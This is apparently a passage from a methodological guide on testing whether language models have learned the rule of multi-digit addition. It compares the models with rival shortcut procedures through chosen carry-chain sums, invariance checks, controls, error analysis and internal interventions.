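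A weak rival makes a test look better than it is. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), a study of language-understanding tests, used one simple classifier to find the questions that a shortcut could answer, and acknowledges that a stronger one would have found more. A tester should therefore keep improving the rivals, for instance by giving the lookahead another column, until they fail somewhere within the stated range.

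If the tester also trains the system, a made-up rule can provide a cleaner baseline. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) describes a rule in which the answer is the sum plus 18 if the first number is at least as large as the second, and the sum plus 9 otherwise, so 5 + 3 is 26 and 3 + 5 is 17. The answer never equals the ordinary sum, so a model can't score by adding. A matched control uses the same answers shuffled among the problems, which leaves no rule to find. The control's score on new problems is what chance and memory produce without a rule.

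### Step 3: Choose inputs on which the rule and the rivals disagree

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, turned this idea into a method for comparing image-recognition networks. They tested nine networks trained to read handwritten digits. Ordinary digits hardly distinguished the networks, so for each pair they adjusted images until the two networks classified them as different digits, such as a 7 and a 3. They then showed 720 of these images to 30 people. No person's answer could match both networks' answers, so every image counted against at least one network.

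A tester can also work out by hand where rival methods give different answers. Baeumel and colleagues built five sets of 100 sums to test their one-column lookahead, which guesses when the next column sums to 9. The table gives an example from each set and shows whether the lookahead and two other methods, added here for comparison, get the hundreds digit right.

| Sum | Ignores carries | One-column lookahead, no carry if undecided | One-column lookahead, guesses if undecided |
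|---|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124 = 355 | right | right | right |
| 236 + 125 = 361 | right | right | right |
| 246 + 155 = 401 | wrong | wrong | right half the time |
| 252 + 163 = 415 | wrong | right | right |
| 256 + 142 = 398 | right | right | right half the time |

The last sum has no carry, so a system that has trouble with it has trouble with columns that sum to 9, not with carrying in general.

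Sometimes a rival gives the same answers as the rule throughout the stated range. In that case, only evidence from inside the system can distinguish them.

Choosing the inputs also greatly reduces the number of sums a test needs. The following example is this report's own calculation. Suppose a rival looks three columns ahead and writes no carry if all three sum to 9. By the lookahead formula given earlier, it gets 7 × 0.001 × 0.45, or about 0.3 percent, of random ten-digit sums wrong. The chance that 100 random sums reveal no error is

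(1 − 0.00315)^100 = 0.73.

A tester who relied on 100 random sums would therefore miss this rival about 73 percent of the time, and would need about 950 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error. Each extra column of lookahead multiplies the number of sums needed by roughly ten.

| Columns the rival looks ahead | Random ten-digit sums it gets wrong | Chance of no error in 100 sums | Chance of no error in 1,000 sums |
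|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 percent | 3 percent | almost 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 percent | 73 percent | 4 percent |
| 4 | 0.03 percent | 97 percent | 76 percent |

The alternative is to build a sum with a longer carry chain, such as

5,312,624,731 + 2,343,375,542 = 7,656,000,273.

The hundreds column gives 7 + 5 = 12, and each of the next three columns sums to 9, so the carry from the hundreds reaches the millions. The three-column rival doesn't use the hundreds column when it writes the millions digit, so it leaves out the carry and writes 5 instead of 6. It makes this mistake on every sum built the same way. A rival that guessed whether to add the carry would be right half the time, and would get ten such sums in a row right only about once in a thousand tries.

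The tester should vary the digits and the position of the chain, because a system could learn that 5,555 + 4,445 "rolls over" to a round number. The tester should also pair each sum with a near-identical one that lacks the carry. Changing the 7 in the first number to a 1 gives 5,312,624,131 + 2,343,375,542 = 7,655,999,673, and a system that always expects a carry will get this sum wrong.

### Step 4: Test relations that the rule guarantees

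A system that has learned the rule for addition should give the same answer to 38 + 47 and 47 + 38. Its answers should not depend on the symbols used for the digits, and if it adds b to a and then subtracts b, it should get a. A tester can check the first and last of these relations without knowing any correct sums.

To check whether the order of the numbers affects the answer, the tester has to ask each sum more than once, as Yan and colleagues did. If each order is asked ten times, even a system that gets half of all sums wrong at random would be right every time in one order and wrong every time in the other for only about one pair in a million.

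The tester can change the notation by using another number base. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 and three other models two-digit sums in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. To check whether the models understood the notation, they also asked for the whole number that follows a given one. In base 9, which has no digit 9, the number after 18 is 20. A model that answers 19 is still counting in base 10, so the tester can't tell from its sums whether it can add in base 9.

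A model that passes this check may still do worse for reasons unrelated to the rule. Base 11 needs an extra digit, and numbers in base 9 are slightly longer on average. All four models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, probably because 8 and 16 are common in writing about computers. Testing several unfamiliar notations shows how much familiarity matters.

Invented symbols raise a similar problem. *Semantic Deception* (2025) gave models sums of three to five digits in made-up symbols, along with a dictionary. The models had to translate each sum before adding, so a wrong answer could come from either step. A tester can separate the two by also asking for the translation alone.

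For the third relation, the tester should ask the model for a + b in one conversation and ask it to subtract b from the answer in another, because a model given both parts together could cancel b without adding anything.

A wrong rule can satisfy all three relations. Suppose a system ignores every carry and borrow. It answers 27 + 45 with 62. For 62 − 45, it calculates 12 − 5 = 7 in the units and 6 − 4 = 2 in the tens, which returns it to 27. Its answers don't depend on the order of the numbers or on the symbols either. Tests of relations can expose inconsistent answers, but the tester still has to check whether the answers are correct.

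### Step 5: Vary the length and keep other difficulties fixed

Longer random sums also have more borderline columns, those with totals of 9 or 10. A ten-digit sum has about two, and a hundred-digit sum has about twenty. If a system does worse on the longer sums, the cause could be the length or the extra borderline columns.

A tester can hold the number of borderline columns constant, as Bie and colleagues did, or keep the difficult part of a sum the same and add easy columns around it. For example, the tester can put thirty columns such as 2 + 3 in front of the ten-digit sum above to make a forty-digit sum. If accuracy falls, the system has trouble with length. The tester can then keep the numbers at forty digits and extend the carry chain from three columns to twenty. If accuracy falls this time, that points to trouble with carrying.

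The lengths should also fit how the system tokenizes digits. For a model that groups digits in threes, lengths of 12, 15 and 18 are fair, because a thirteenth digit would create a token of a different size.

Shintani likewise added one difficulty at a time: first the longer layout, then true three-digit sums without a carry into the hundreds, then sums with such a carry, and then sums whose answers reached the thousands. The first stage a system fails shows which difficulty to investigate.

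The way accuracy falls as the numbers grow doesn't prove whether a system has the rule. Barman and colleagues expect a system that has it to get worse gradually, if at all, and take an abrupt collapse as a sign that it lacks the rule. But a one-column lookahead also declines gradually without the rule, and a model that has the rule may collapse abruptly because it reaches the limit on how much text it can write.

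### Step 6: Compare the errors with each rival's predictions

A wrong answer is informative if different procedures lead to different wrong answers. The sum from step 3 works well for this. Like the problems used to diagnose subtraction bugs in children, it gives a different result for each procedure:

| Procedure | Answer to 5,312,624,731 + 2,343,375,542 |
|---|---|
| Column addition | 7,656,000,273 |
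| Ignores carries | 7,655,999,273 |
| Looks one column ahead | 7,655,990,273 |
| Looks two columns ahead | 7,655,900,273 |
| Looks three columns ahead | 7,655,000,273 |
| Shifts the first number one place to the left | 55,469,622,852 |

The three lookaheads in this table write no carry if the digits they check don't determine whether there is one. One matching answer could be a coincidence, so the tester should use the first few errors to choose a rival and then check that rival's predictions on new sums.

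A tester sorting thousands of errors needs an exact definition of each type. Bie and colleagues first set aside answers at least 50 percent longer than the correct one. Next they looked for errors from adding misaligned numbers, and last for errors at borderline carries. For these, they checked whether the first wrong digit from the left was off by 1 in the direction that a mistaken carry would produce. About 18,000 errors fitted at least one of the last two categories, and only 543 of them fitted both.

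An error category is useful only if random errors rarely fall into it. Replacing one digit of a long random sum with a random wrong digit would produce a borderline-carry error only about 2 percent of the time. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors are borderline-carry errors, so chance can't explain them.

Repeated attempts help distinguish slips from lasting faults. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight reasoning models 32 attempts at each problem. Every model solved every ordinary addition problem of up to ten digits at least once. On three-digit sums in base 7, the smallest model got 8 percent right at the first attempt and solved 98 percent within 32. If slips were independent and equally likely on every problem, the model would have an 8 percent chance of success on each attempt and would solve 1 − 0.92^32, or 93 percent,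 of the problems within 32 attempts. Slips could therefore account for most of its first-attempt failures.

The result was different for a larger model on six-digit multiplication in base 7. It got 14 percent right at first and solved 84 percent within 32 attempts. The same calculation predicts 99 percent, so some problems must have been much harder for the model than others. Liu and colleagues caution that 32 failures don't prove a model will never succeed.

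One success in 32 attempts doesn't prove much either, because a lookahead that guesses an undecided carry will almost certainly guess right at least once. The tester should also check which digits change between attempts. Random slips can occur in any column, but the lookahead's answers change only where a carry was undecided.

### Step 7: Run controls

Before concluding that a system can't add, the tester should check that it can read the problem. The simplest control is to ask it to copy both numbers, and another is to ask for the digit in a particular place. If a system reads each forty-digit number correctly 90 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, misreading alone would limit its accuracy on addition to about 81 percent.

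The wording of the question also affects the score. When Yan and colleagues put their sums into short stories, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on six-digit numbers rose from 89.3 to 97.0 percent. A tester who uses only one format can't tell how much of a low score comes from the format.

A tester should run the same test on a known lookup table and a known calculator. If the calculator scores below 100 percent, something is wrong with the questions or the scoring. If the table passes, the test can't detect tables, as happened with the filtered lookup table that seemed to contain a trigonometric algorithm. A third useful control is a calculator that makes a random mistake in one column out of a hundred. The analysis should identify it as a system that has the rule but makes occasional mistakes.

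*Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) reports a check of this kind for models of how people compare faces. When the true model was known, images chosen to make the models disagree identified it more accurately than other images did. The advantage was greatest when the responses were noisy, as they are when the system being tested makes slips.

A model may also have seen the test answers in training. Finding a question on the web doesn't prove that a model has memorized it, so *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded 100 questions to see whether accuracy would fall. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) searched the web for phrases from its questions and checked whether short word sequences in large collections of text made the right answers predictable. These checks can't be complete when the training data are secret,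 as *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* acknowledges, so new questions are better.

New addition questions are easy to produce, since a random pair of twenty-digit numbers has almost certainly never appeared anywhere. Sums such as 999 + 1 are much more likely to be in the training data.

Finally, the tester should check the system's records to see whether it ran code. If it did, its errors may have nothing to do with addition. Bie and colleagues, for example, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro made copying mistakes when it used code.

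### Step 8: Change the suspected mechanism

If the tester has access to the inside of the network, she can change a part of it and predict the new answer. Suppose one part seems to hold the carry out of the hundreds column. The tester runs the network on the ten-digit sum from step 3 and saves that part's activity. She then runs it on the twin without a carry, whose answer is 7,655,999,673, and inserts the saved activity. If this part holds the carry and later steps use it as column addition requires, the answer should change to 7,656,000,673, with the hundreds digit still 6.

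This prediction is much stricter than predicting a fall in accuracy, which almost any damage could cause. The tester should also insert activity from an equally large part chosen at random, to check that the effect is specific.

A tester who can retrain the network can change its training data instead, as Shintani did to repair the hundreds digit that only signalled a carry. On one set of sums, the signalling digit initially scored 288 points higher than the correct digit. Its lead was 336 points after extra practice on familiar sums, but after the same amount of practice aimed at the fault, it scored 110 points lower than the correct digit. The comparison doesn't identify the weights responsible.

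If a network uses a running count of its steps, the tester can shift the count, as He and Wu did, and see whether the answers change.

### What each result permits one to conclude

The last column lists other causes that a tester should exclude before drawing the conclusion in the middle.

| Result | Permitted conclusion | Possible confounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all random new sums are right | The system is more than a table of its training sums | Leaked items, tool use |
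| Sums with long carry chains are right as often as others | It does not depend on a lookahead shorter than those chains | Leaked items, tool use |
| Only sums with long carry chains are wrong | It has trouble passing a carry along | Execution slips, tokens that divide the chain |
| One order is always right and the other always wrong | Some of its facts or steps depend on the order | Execution slips, if there were few attempts |
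| Sums are right in digits and wrong in new symbols | Its skill with digits does not carry over to this notation | Unfamiliar format, tokens, errors in translation |
| Accuracy falls gradually with length | Errors become more likely on longer sums, under a rule or a patchwork | Execution slips, tokens, more borderline columns |
| Accuracy collapses at one length | Some part of the system does not work beyond that length | Tokens, limits on the length of the output |
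| Errors on new sums match one rival's predictions | That rival describes how the system goes wrong | Execution slips that favour the same columns |
| Long sums are right only when the system can run code | The system with code adds by the rule | Copying errors, which can hide good calculation |
| Changing an internal carry changes exactly the predicted digits | The network uses that carry on sums of this kind | Damage that any change of the same size would cause |

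A tester can't extend any of these conclusions to all lengths from answers alone, but also needs to know how the system is built, as with the guarantee from He and Wu.

### The objection that people fail these tests too

Most adults would get some of these sums wrong, particularly those written in letters. If such mistakes prove that a language model lacks the rule, they seem to prove the same about people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a double standard in which testers excuse people's mistakes as slips but count a model's mistakes as evidence against it. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation", which means judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability.

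The objection rests on a distinction between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, its use on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) warns against assuming that every failure by a model shows a lack of competence, since other demands of the task may be responsible. Test conditions also often differ between people and models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people may receive instructions and practice trials, while models have to answer without any examples.

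This is a good reason to give people and models the same instructions, practice and time, but it doesn't make the tests useless. Wu and colleagues concede that people might do worse in an unfamiliar notation when time is short, but expect them to recover if they have enough time to think and revise. They did not test people. They gave GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples in each base, which narrowed but did not close the gap between base 10 and bases 9, 11 and 16.

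Unlimited time and a chance to check can help separate slips from a missing rule. Suppose a clerk gets 10 percent of long sums wrong through random slips and does each sum twice. Both answers will be right 81 percent of the time and both wrong 1 percent of the time, so when the two agree, they are right at least 81 times out of 82. When they disagree, the clerk knows to try again. But a child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will get the same wrong answer on the second attempt, and so will a lookahead that writes no carry whenever it cannot determine whether there is one. The equivalent test for a language model allows long written work and several separate attempts, without telling the model which answers were wrong.

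The pattern of errors also helps identify their cause. A tired person's mistakes should be spread over many columns and become more common towards the end of a long session. If a system keeps failing when the carry passes through more than three columns, and rarely fails otherwise, tiredness is a poor explanation. But people may also find long carry chains harder, so it is best to compare the system with people who have done the same sums.

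When a person and a model get the same score, the tester may have to draw different conclusions about them. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that short exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few typical ways. A good exam includes a question to catch each of them. The same exam is valid for a model only if models misunderstand the concept in the same ways.

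"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 percent of the time. But even after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40 percent of the tasks that required them to produce an example. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then wrote lines that didn't fit it.

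A school test of addition can be adequate for a child but not for a network. Teachers look for forgotten carries and misaligned columns, which a few three-digit sums will reveal. They have no reason to set a ten-digit sum to check whether a pupil looks exactly three columns ahead, but a network might do so.
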